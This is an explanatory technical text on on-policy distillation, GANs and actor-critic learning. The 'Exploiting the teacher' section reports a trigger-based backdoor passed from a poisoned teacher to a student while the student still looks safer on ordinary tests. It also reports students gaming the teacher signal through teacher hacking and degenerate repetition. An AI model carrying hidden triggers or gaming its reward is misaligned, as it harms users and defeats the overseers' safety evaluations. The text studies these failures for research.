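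In the full gradient, each token gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, because it affects what the student writes next. Gu and colleagues kept the later rewards and found that students learned to give empty answers. This happened because the average reward at any position is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive and longer answers collect more penalties. The researchers corrected this by dividing the later rewards by the number of remaining tokens. They also reduced the variance of the updates by computing the average over the student's next token exactly, instead of estimating it from the sampled token. Students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters followed instructions better when trained this way than with standard distillation.

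*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, uses a simpler rule that gives each token only its own reward. The company acknowledges that including later rewards is more correct mathematically, but found no improvement from doing so in practice. The simpler rule treats the student's text as fixed, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The student learns what to write at each position, but gets no credit for reaching positions where it and the teacher agree.

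In one of the company's examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and calculated a number, when the right answer was that none are left because they melt. The teacher, which could solve the problem, penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning by giving them low probability. The final wrong answer drew almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. The reward measures whether the teacher would continue the text in the same way, and a sensible continuation of a mistaken argument may lead to a false conclusion.

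### What the method costs

On-policy distillation gives the student a score for every token, whereas reinforcement learning with a score at the end gives it one number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. To estimate how much computation this saves, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths. The company first trained the model on 400,000 prompts with answers written by another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a high-school competition. It then compared two ways of reaching 70%.

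| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | Student's computation (10²⁰ operations) | Teacher's computation (10²⁰ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400,000 prompts | 60% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Continuing to 2 million prompts | about 70%, extrapolated | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Continuing to train on the teacher's answers would take about 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if those answers already exist, and about 30 times as much if the developer has to generate them. Nobody ran the continued training, however. Thinking Machines extended the trend from the first 400,000 prompts, and noted that this assumes progress would not stall. The comparison also seems to leave out the first stage, since the figures for continuing are four times those for the first 400,000 prompts. Adding that stage to both sides reduces the ratios to about 3.4 and 4.4.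 The company counted the computation of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual run used another 8-billion-parameter model, which performed slightly better.

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation, not counting the computation used to make the teacher. Reinforcement learning had to search for a good way to solve the problems, while the copy only had to learn it from the teacher. On-policy distillation therefore replaces that search only if someone has already done it.

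The Qwen team had reported a similar saving earlier in 2025. According to figures Thinking Machines quotes from the Qwen3 technical report, a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after off-policy distillation rose to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation instead. Two 2026 reports, on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, describe on-policy distillation in which a single student learns from multiple teachers, each strong in a particular field such as maths or coding.

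The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained a Qwen3 chat model on its internal documents mixed with general conversations. The model's accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original chat model as a teacher on general prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and accuracy on the document questions rose to 41%, although this stage used none of the documents.

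### A teacher that has the solution

A model can act as its own teacher if the teacher copy has extra information. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student attempts a problem. The same model, with a reference solution added to its prompt, then computes probabilities for each token of the attempt. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher should give lower probability to a step that leads away from it, so the student gets token-by-token feedback without a larger model. The reference solutions provide ground truth, whereas in ordinary on-policy distillation the only ground truth is whatever went into training the teacher.

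The best next step may depend on whether a model has the solution. A teacher that has it might go straight to the right method, while a student without it needs to try several methods and check the results. Training the student to imitate the teacher could discourage useful exploration.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), an audit of the method, reports a case in which training hurt the model's performance. With extended reasoning switched off for both teacher and student, the model's average score on five sets of competition problems fell from 16.1% to 13.9% after 60 updates, then recovered to 15.2% after 100. When the researchers switched extended reasoning on for the test, the score stayed within 0.4 points of its original 60.4% over the first 60 updates. Access to the solution was therefore not enough to make the model a useful teacher in this configuration.

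### When the teacher's signal fades

DAgger assumes an expert who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up. A language model acting as the teacher may not know, because text full of a weaker model's mistakes is unlike the text it learned from. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested this by having a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and was less confident about the next token. It stayed much more confident when continuing its own text.

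A teacher without a clear preference gives the student little to learn from. If it assigns 0.1 to each of ten tokens, ln p is the same for all of them, so the reward depends only on the student's own probabilities and contains no information about which token is right. This reward seems to weaken the student's existing habits, since a token to which the student gives 0.4 would earn ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.4, and become less likely. Liu and colleagues, however, argue that it reinforces those habits.

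They also trained students with different limits on answer length and compared plain on-policy distillation with their remedy. The remedy adds a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next position. The table averages their scores over three years of AIME problems.

| Longest answer in training | Plain on-policy distillation | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4% | 33.9% |
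| 9,000 tokens | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1% | 39.3% |

The plain method lost about two points between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. With roughly 90 problems, this small drop could be partly chance, but it fits the handoff experiment.

Training can also stall when answers are not especially long. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, ran 200 updates with seven student-teacher pairs. Two of the teachers were copies of the student given further reinforcement learning (RL), and the other five were larger models.

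| Student and task | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain (points) | Gap to teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Same model after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Same model after RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 15.6% |
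| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

With the larger teachers, a measure of gradient strength fell about tenfold in the runs the researchers examined, while more than 60% of the loss remained. Training on the teacher's written answers first didn't fix this. The two RL-trained copies differed from their students by only 0.03% and 0.5% in weight space. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a student can approach a teacher that is close enough. Similarly, Stanton and colleagues' students matched the teacher only when they started near its weights. But the proof doesn't explain why the gradient weakened with the larger teachers, and Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

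A teacher can still be useful when the loss stalls. The largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher whose student never got close to matching it. Distilling from a single RL-trained copy of the student achieves little, because that copy is already a better model of the same size. Such copies are more useful as teachers when there are several, each with a different skill to pass on to one model.

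### Exploiting the teacher

A student that successfully matches its teacher can also acquire the teacher's faults. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that used a teacher deliberately trained to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A clean student trained on prompts containing the trigger acquired the same behaviour. It also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

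A student can also move closer to its teacher while getting further from the real goal. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this *teacher hacking*. To measure it against a known ground truth, they used one language model, the oracle, to define the correct distribution of answers. They trained a teacher on the oracle's answers and a student on the teacher's probabilities. They used the student's distance from the teacher as the proxy score and its distance from the oracle as the true score, where lower is better for both.

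When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The researchers measured both distances on held-out prompts, so memorising the training answers can't be the whole explanation. The choice of data made a large difference:

- Fresh answers in every pass prevented the effect, whether the teacher or the student wrote them.
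- Stopping after one to three passes through the fixed set also avoided it.
- Two or three answers per prompt, instead of one, reduced it.
- Fewer prompts with more answers each, for the same total, made it worse, although the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed.

Fresh text from the teacher also worked, so the protection came from varied data and didn't require the student's own outputs. These main experiments used T5 models and the forward divergence on tasks such as summarisation.

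With the reverse divergence and long answers, a student can also lower its average divergence by repeating itself. Gu and colleagues noticed that small students sometimes repeated phrases, and that the teacher scored the repetitions highly. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports a student that wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in its answers to maths problems. After enough repetitions, any good language model predicts another one, so the student's and teacher's predictions become similar. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions made the divergence 63 times smaller. If a student has an average divergence of 0.1 over a 500-token solution and then repeats a phrase for another 500 tokens, its average falls to about 0.05, although the solution is no better.

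Thinking Machines calls the reverse divergence "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. This holds for each token given the text before it, but the student writes that text. Gu and colleagues' version rewards a token for leading to text on which the models agree. The simpler version doesn't, but once the student starts repeating itself, the teacher's probabilities do little to discourage further repetition.

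Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, which made degenerate text less common in training. Liu and colleagues' remedy for fading signals can make the problem worse, because the teacher also becomes very confident when text repeats in a loop. When they gave their added reward ten times its usual weight, the student began to repeat itself, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 37.1%.

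## Training a generator through a discriminator

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already does the task well. Often a developer has only a collection of good examples, such as photographs of faces, and wants a model that makes new ones like them. Comparing each output with the photographs pixel by pixel doesn't help much, because a convincing new face won't match any of them. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) instead trains a discriminator to judge the outputs alongside the generator that produces them.

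Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the method its name and standard form. A network called the *generator* turns random numbers z into an output G(z). A second network, the *discriminator*, takes an example x and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the real data and not from the generator. Both train on the same quantity:

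V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real examples and the second over random inputs. Training the discriminator raises V by moving D towards 1 on real examples and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator lowers V. This is a minimax game, written as min_G max_D V(D, G).

### The training loop

1. Draw a batch of real examples and a batch of random inputs, and run the generator on the random inputs.
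2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by a small step that raises the average of ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(G(z))). Repeat steps 1 and 2 k times.
3. Draw new random inputs, and adjust the generator's weights by a small step that lowers the average of ln(1 − D(G(z))), leaving the discriminator's weights alone.
4. Return to step 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once per generator update (k = 1), the option that requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would require too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset.

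In step 3, the chain rule gives the gradient for the generator's weights θ:

∇ ln(1 − D(G(z))) = −1/(1 − D) × ∂D/∂x × ∂G/∂θ

For an image, ∂D/∂x measures how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel, and ∂G/∂θ measures how each pixel changes with the generator's weights. If darkening a pixel would raise D, training adjusts the weights to darken it. The generator never receives a real photograph, so everything it learns about the data comes through these derivatives.

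Each discriminator update includes real examples, which provide ground truth. By contrast, the judge that scored Melbourne above Canberra was frozen, so nothing corrected it when the proposer's answers changed. If a generator settled on one bad output, that output would fill the discriminator's next batches, and training would lower the score the discriminator gives it.

### What the best discriminator computes

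Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains to its optimum. An output x that has probability p_data in the real data and p_gen under the generator contributes this much to V:

p_data ln D + p_gen ln(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is p_data/D − p_gen/(1 − D). It equals zero when

D* = p_data / (p_data + p_gen)

Write m for the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_gen)/2. Then D* is ½ p_data/m, and 1 − D* is ½ p_gen/m. Substituting these into V produces a ln ½ from each of the two averages, and the rest is a pair of KL divergences:

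V(D*, G) = −ln 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_gen‖m)

Half the sum of those two KL terms is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD). It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they don't overlap. Lowering V against the best discriminator therefore brings the generator's distribution closer to the data's. At the minimum the two distributions are the same, and D* is ½ everywhere.

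In a coin-toss example, the data are half heads and half tails, and the generator produces heads 90% of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, for heads and 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for tails. V is then −1.18, compared with a minimum of −1.39, and the JSD is 0.10. The generator's part of the objective, ln(1 − D), is −0.44 for heads and −1.79 for tails, so it can lower V by producing more tails. If it moves to 80% heads, the best discriminator's values become 0.38 and 0.71. Both values reach 0.5 when the generator produces heads half the time.

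Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges to the data distribution under conditions like those in the coin example. The discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, and the generator changes its probabilities directly, in small steps. V is then convex in those probabilities, so it has no local minimum other than the global one. In practice, training changes the generator's weights, each of which affects many outputs at once, and the problem is no longer convex. The discriminator takes one step per generator update instead of reaching its optimum. Both averages in V also come from samples, and the real sample may be small. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged most of this and relied on neural networks' good performance in practice.

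### When the discriminator wins

Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, and the discriminator soon rejects them with near certainty. If the generator is trained to minimize ln(1 − D), the gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit is −D. At D = 0.01, its magnitude is only 0.01, so the generator learns most slowly when its images are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained the generator to maximize ln D(G(z)), which makes the gradient 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same image. This *non-saturating loss* does not change the game's solution.

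A generator gets no training signal from a discriminator whose slopes with respect to the image are zero. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that a well-trained discriminator tends to have such slopes. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A generator that receives 100 random numbers can reach a surface of at most 100 dimensions in that space, and real images probably occupy a thin surface of their own. Two such surfaces may cross, but they almost never run along each other. A discriminator can therefore return 1 on practically every real image and 0 on practically every generated one, and be flat around both. The JSD stays at ln 2 however close the surfaces are, so it gives the generator no gradient.

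Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced very good images. In the most extreme case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates. A developer using the original loss therefore has to train the discriminator enough to guide the generator, but stop before the gradient becomes too small to learn from.

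With the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew instead, but they also became noisier, and following them made the images worse. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, against the best discriminator, this loss has the same gradient as KL(p_gen‖p_data) − 2 JSD. Because of the minus sign, the JSD term pushes the two distributions apart. In the coin example, the KL term pushes the probability of heads down with a strength of 2.20 and the JSD term pushes it up with a strength of 1.35, so the net push of 0.85 is still in the right direction. The KL term puts the generator's distribution first, which makes it mode-seeking. This fits GANs' reputation for producing sharp images with too little variety.

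Adding random noise to real and generated images before they reach the discriminator makes the two distributions overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou warned that the generator's update must also use noisy images. Otherwise, training doesn't ensure that the discriminator is accurate on the thin surface where the generator's noise-free images lie, and the generator can learn to produce meaningless images that score well.

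### A distance with a usable slope

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work, measured as mass times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other. Suppose every real example lies at 0 on a line and every generated example lies at θ. The JSD is ln 2 for any nonzero θ, while the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generated examples approach the real ones.

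Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is impractical for images, but the distance also has an equivalent form:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The maximum is over all functions f that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the example with θ = 3, the best choice is f(x) = −x, whose slope is the same at 3 as at 0.1. A neural network represents f. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and is trained to score real examples higher than generated ones. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic, although it does the job of a discriminator and doesn't estimate future reward. Because its slopes don't vanish as it improves, they recommend training it as close to the optimum as possible, and they updated it five times per generator update.

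To limit the slope, they cut every weight back to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping drove the weights to the two ends of the permitted range and produced overly simple functions. In a 12-layer network, the gradients either exploded or vanished from layer to layer. Gulrajani and colleagues instead added a *gradient penalty* to the discriminator's loss:

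10 × (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. The penalty pushes the slope towards 1 only at such points, because checking it everywhere would be impossible.

They then drew 200 network designs at random and trained each one on small ImageNet pictures, once as a standard GAN and once with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty. The table shows how many designs exceeded various thresholds on the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary.

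| Minimum score | Standard GAN | Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 200 |
| 3 | 111 | 198 |
| 5 | 42 | 189 |
| 7 | 6 | 109 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Gulrajani and colleagues chose the range of designs to show where their method works, so the counts don't describe GANs in general. Their method trained many more designs successfully than the standard loss did, but they report that its image quality was only comparable for equivalent designs.

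### Collapse and cycling

A generator can also score well with the discriminator while producing very few different outputs. This is *mode collapse*, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario" and blamed on training the generator too much between discriminator updates. Against a fixed discriminator, the best generator produces only whatever scores highest. If the discriminator for the coin stayed at 0.36 for heads and 0.83 for tails, the best generator would produce tails every time. A retrained discriminator would then give tails 0.33 and heads 1, and the best generator would produce heads every time. The generator would keep switching between the two and never reach an even mix.

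Arjovsky and colleagues claimed that mode collapse is impossible if the discriminator is trained to its optimum, which their loss allows. But five updates with clipped weights don't guarantee that the discriminator reaches its optimum. Gulrajani and colleagues later tried several training methods on the same set of designs. The clipped Wasserstein version and every other method except their own were unstable or suffered mode collapse on some of the designs.

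Collapse is hard to detect from single examples, since one toss of tails looks normal. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced *minibatch discrimination*, which gives the discriminator information about how similar each example is to the others in its batch. Suppose each batch of eight tosses comes entirely from the data or entirely from a generator that always produces tails. The best discriminator that scores each toss separately gives tails a 0.33 probability of being real. Only one in 256 real batches is all tails, so a discriminator with access to the whole batch can lower that probability to 1/257, or about 0.004, for each toss in an all-tails batch. The gradient also depends on how the examples differ, which gives the generator a direction towards more variety.

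Cycling can happen even when both networks take small steps and follow their own gradients correctly, because each network's step changes the other's gradient. In a simple example, V = xy, one player changes x to lower V and the other changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, players who take turns circle the solution at roughly the same distance. If they move at the same time, their distance from it grows by 0.5% each round, or 64% over 100 rounds.

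One remedy for this circling is *historical averaging*, which penalises a network for moving far from the average of its past weights. The average of all the points on a circle is its centre, so the penalty pulls the weights towards the centre. Another remedy is to give the two networks different learning rates. Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that this leads to a stable equilibrium under certain assumptions, but the equilibrium is only local, and the generator may still have collapsed there.

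### A discriminator that memorises its examples

The discriminator can learn what real images look like only from its training images. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) reports training a GAN called StyleGAN2 on subsets of a set of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began the same way, but the generated images eventually stopped improving and then got worse, and this happened sooner with less data.

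The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart. The generated images began to deteriorate at about the point where the overlap disappeared. As the scores separated, real photographs that Karras and colleagues had kept out of training scored more and more like generated images. The discriminator was recognising its training photographs instead of judging realism. Its gradients came to depend on a handful of features, so the generator could produce nonsensical images as long as those features were right. Making the discriminator smaller didn't prevent this and generally made the results worse.

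Image classifiers avoid overfitting through *augmentation*, which means training on rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of each picture. In a GAN, adding rotated faces to the data teaches the generator to make rotated faces. Karras and colleagues instead applied random changes to every image the discriminator received, real or generated, including during the generator's updates. The generator then has to make images that match the real ones after both have gone through the same distortion.

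This works only if different distributions remain distinguishable after the distortion. If the distortion turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, a set of upright faces and a set of sideways faces both end up with a quarter of the images in each orientation, so training doesn't push the generator toward upright ones. If the distortion is skipped 20% of the time, 40% of the real photographs stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other orientations. A generator that made sideways faces would produce a different pattern, which the discriminator could detect. In practice, Karras and colleagues found that distortions were unlikely to leak into the generated images as long as each was applied less than 80% of the time.

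The right amount of augmentation depends on the dataset. With 2,000 photographs, strong augmentation worked best, while with 140,000 (the full collection plus mirror images) every kind made the results worse. The training program therefore adjusted the augmentation probability during training, raising it when more than about 80% of the training photographs received a positive logit and lowering it when fewer did. The next table gives the results for training from scratch. The error is the *kernel inception distance* multiplied by 1,000. This distance compares a classifier's internal features on real and generated images.

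| Dataset | Training images | Error without augmentation | Error with adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from artworks | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | about 5,000 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Augmentation has limits. On the subset of 2,000 faces, the program eventually applied the changes almost all the time, beyond the safe level, and image quality had started to decline once the probability of applying them passed about 0.5. Karras and colleagues say augmentation is no substitute for collecting more real data.

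### Who had the idea first

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disputes that this kind of training began in 2014. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, points to a system he published in 1990 with two networks, a controller and a world model. The controller takes actions, and the world model learns to predict their effects by minimising its prediction error. The controller is rewarded for that same error, so it learns to seek out situations that the world model can't yet predict. The controller can learn from gradients that pass through the world model.

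To get a GAN from this setup, Schmidhuber limits each episode to one action and gives the controller only random input. The action is an image, and the environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given dataset and 0 if it doesn't. In a fixed share of episodes, a real image from the dataset replaces the controller's image. The world model, which predicts the 1 or 0, is now a discriminator, and the controller is a generator rewarded for the discriminator's errors. He adds that a GAN can also be seen as a modified actor-critic method.

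A second precursor is *predictability minimisation*, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991. An encoder turns each image into a set of numbers, and a predictor learns to predict each number from the others. The encoder learns to make the predictor fail, which pushes the numbers towards statistical independence.

The conference version of the 2014 GAN paper discusses predictability minimisation. According to Schmidhuber, Goodfellow and colleagues said it differs from a GAN in two ways: it uses competition only as a regulariser (an added constraint on some other task) rather than as the sole training criterion, and it isn't a minimax game. Schmidhuber rejects both claims. He quotes his group's papers from 1996 and 1999, which state that the code units maximise essentially the same objective that the predictors minimise, and notes that the system was also trained with no other task.

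He seems to be right on both points, but the systems also differ in that the encoder in predictability minimisation takes images as input, whereas a GAN's generator produces them. Schmidhuber explains how a decoder could turn the older system into an image generator, and acknowledges that, as far as he knows, none of the original papers mentioned this use. The derivation from artificial curiosity also looks sound, but it depends on an environment designed to reward imitating a dataset, whereas the 1990 system was meant for exploration. He credits a 2010 web post by Olli Niemitalo with an earlier GAN that filled in missing data. The adversarial principle therefore predates 2014 by more than two decades. Goodfellow and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to generating data from noise and to prove that the ideal solution reproduces the data distribution.

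### Adversarial losses in current image models

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, have since replaced GANs in most leading image generators. They are slow, so developers distil them into students that need only a few steps. A student limited to two or four steps usually produces worse images than its teacher, and developers now use discriminators to narrow that gap.

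*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation from a diffusion model with a discriminator that learns to distinguish the student's images from reference images. The discriminator also evaluates the student's partly denoised images. It trains the student through both the non-saturating GAN loss, whose gradient passes through the discriminator, and a policy gradient. The policy gradient uses the discriminator's output as a score and the average score of several images from the same prompt as the baseline.

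Wang and colleagues update the discriminator throughout training because students learn to exploit fixed reward models. Two widely used reward models, for example, give higher scores to overly bright images. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images match detailed prompts, their four-step student of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 84.65, higher than the original model with 40 steps. With two steps, it scored 84.11. A student trained purely to match its teacher would be unlikely to outperform it, but the reference images supply information that the teacher's outputs don't contain. The scores reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from updating the discriminator.

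## Training an actor through a critic

A discriminator can judge an image as soon as the generator produces it. In many other tasks, the reward comes long after the decisions that led to it. Williams's policy gradient then gives every decision in the episode the same credit, so it needs many episodes to separate good decisions from bad ones. An *actor-critic* method adds a critic that learns to predict the reward still to come, so the proposer, called the *actor*, can get feedback after every decision.

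Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used this approach to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. The program pushed the cart left or right, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. This signal could come many steps after the push that caused the failure. One adaptive element chose the pushes, and another used the failure signal to learn how promising each situation was. Within its first 100 attempts, the program kept the pole up for more than 60,000 time steps.

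### One error for both models

At each step, the actor observes a *state* and chooses an *action*. For the cart and pole, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of tilt. In a 1985 follow-up, Selfridge and colleagues divided these four quantities into ranges, which gave 162 possible states. After the action, the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The actor's goal is to maximise the *discounted return*:

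G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a failure gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, failing on the next step gives a return of −1, while failing on the tenth gives −0.39, so the actor gets a higher return by keeping the pole up longer.

The critic's output V(s) is its estimate of the average return from state s if the actor keeps its current policy. It could learn by waiting for the actual return, but a well-balanced pole might stay up indefinitely. A faster method uses the fact that the return from one state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Correct estimates therefore satisfy V(s) = r + γV(s′) on average. The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) is the amount by which a single step departs from this:

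δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The same number updates both models:

Critic: V(s) ← V(s) + βδ

Actor: Δw = αδ ∂ ln q(a|s) / ∂w

Here α and β are step sizes, and q(a|s) is the actor's probability of choosing action a in state s. The actor's rule is Williams's policy gradient with δ in place of the score minus the baseline. If a step turns out better than the critic predicted, δ is positive and the action becomes more likely. If it turns out exactly as predicted, neither model changes. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) describes a simpler actor that changes only the weights for the action it chose, also in proportion to δ.

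Suppose a simplified version has only two states, upright and leaning, whose values both start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. On the first attempt, the pole leans and then falls. On the second, it leans again, but the actor pushes the cart the other way and the pole returns to upright.

| Attempt | Step | Reward | TD error | Updated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright to leaning | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Upright: 0 |
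| 1 | Leaning to fallen | −1 | −1 + 0 − 0 = −1 | Leaning: −0.5 |
| 2 | Upright to leaning | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45 | Upright: −0.225 |
| 2 | Leaning to upright | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−0.225) + 0.5 = +0.30 | Leaning: −0.35 |

The reward is 0 on both steps of the second attempt, but the actor still learns from them. The push that tipped the pole becomes less likely, and the push that saved it becomes more likely. With more states, each further attempt can let the critic predict failure one step earlier.

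The critic's target includes its own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong. Barto compares this to the blind being led by the "slightly less blind", because the target also contains a real reward. If the critic's estimates are off by at most e in every state, the average target is off by at most γe, because the reward is real and the discount factor γ shrinks the error in the next estimate. A target can include n real rewards before it uses an estimate, which lowers the limit to γⁿe. With γ = 0.9, ten real rewards lower it to about 0.35e.

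In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989), Barto, Sutton and Watkins state that these targets are always better on average than the critic's current estimates, when measured by the largest error across all states. An accurate estimate for one state can still get worse if the estimate for the next state is wrong. They also report that a target containing an estimate is often more accurate than the actual return, even though the return has no systematic error. The return depends on every chance event in the rest of the episode, so it varies a lot between attempts.

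### A baseline or a function to maximise

An actor can use a critic's output as a baseline or as a function to maximise, and the critic's errors do much more damage in the second case.

As with any baseline in Williams's rule, errors in the critic's output don't change the average update as long as the output doesn't depend on the action. But large errors make learning noisier and slower. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the proposer's expected score was 0.3. A critic that output 5 instead would raise the total variance from 0.079 to 13.3.

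The TD error uses the critic both as a baseline and to estimate the value of the next state, which depends on the action. Suppose a left push leads to a state worth −0.4 and a right push to a state worth −0.5, but the critic estimates the second at −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the TD error for the right push is then 0.18 higher than for the left push, when it should be 0.09 lower. The actor learns the wrong push until the critic improves. Sutton and Barto's textbook, which ISIR's *Being Actor-Critic* quotes, reserves the name "actor-critic" for methods that use the critic's estimates of later states in this way, because only those methods introduce bias. Using more real rewards before relying on the critic's estimate reduces the bias but increases the variance. Developers make the same trade-off when they train language models with a *value head*, an extra output that predicts the reward.

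In the second use, the actor changes its action to increase the critic's output. The *deterministic policy gradient* (Silver and colleagues, 2014) and its deep-learning version, DDPG (Lillicrap and colleagues, 2015), work this way in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a motor. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The actor π(s) outputs one action for each state, and the chain rule gives the gradient for its weights θ:

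∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂a × ∂π/∂θ

The actor's gradient comes entirely from the critic, and its update uses no real return. A GAN's generator learns from its discriminator in the same way.

For example, suppose the true value of a steering correction a is −a², so the best correction is 0, and the critic's estimate is −a² + 0.5a. The estimate is correct at a = 0, so a test of the critic's accuracy there would find no error. But the estimate's slope at that point is 0.5 when it should be 0. The actor therefore keeps increasing a until it reaches 0.25, where the critic predicts about +0.06 and the true value is about −0.06.

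### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Maximising also turns random errors into systematic overestimation. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, because it belongs to the action whose error is most positive. The average is about 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100.

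Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect in *Q-learning*, a method that has a critic but no separate actor. The program normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and the critic's target is

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

If n actions have equal true values and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by an average of

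c = ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

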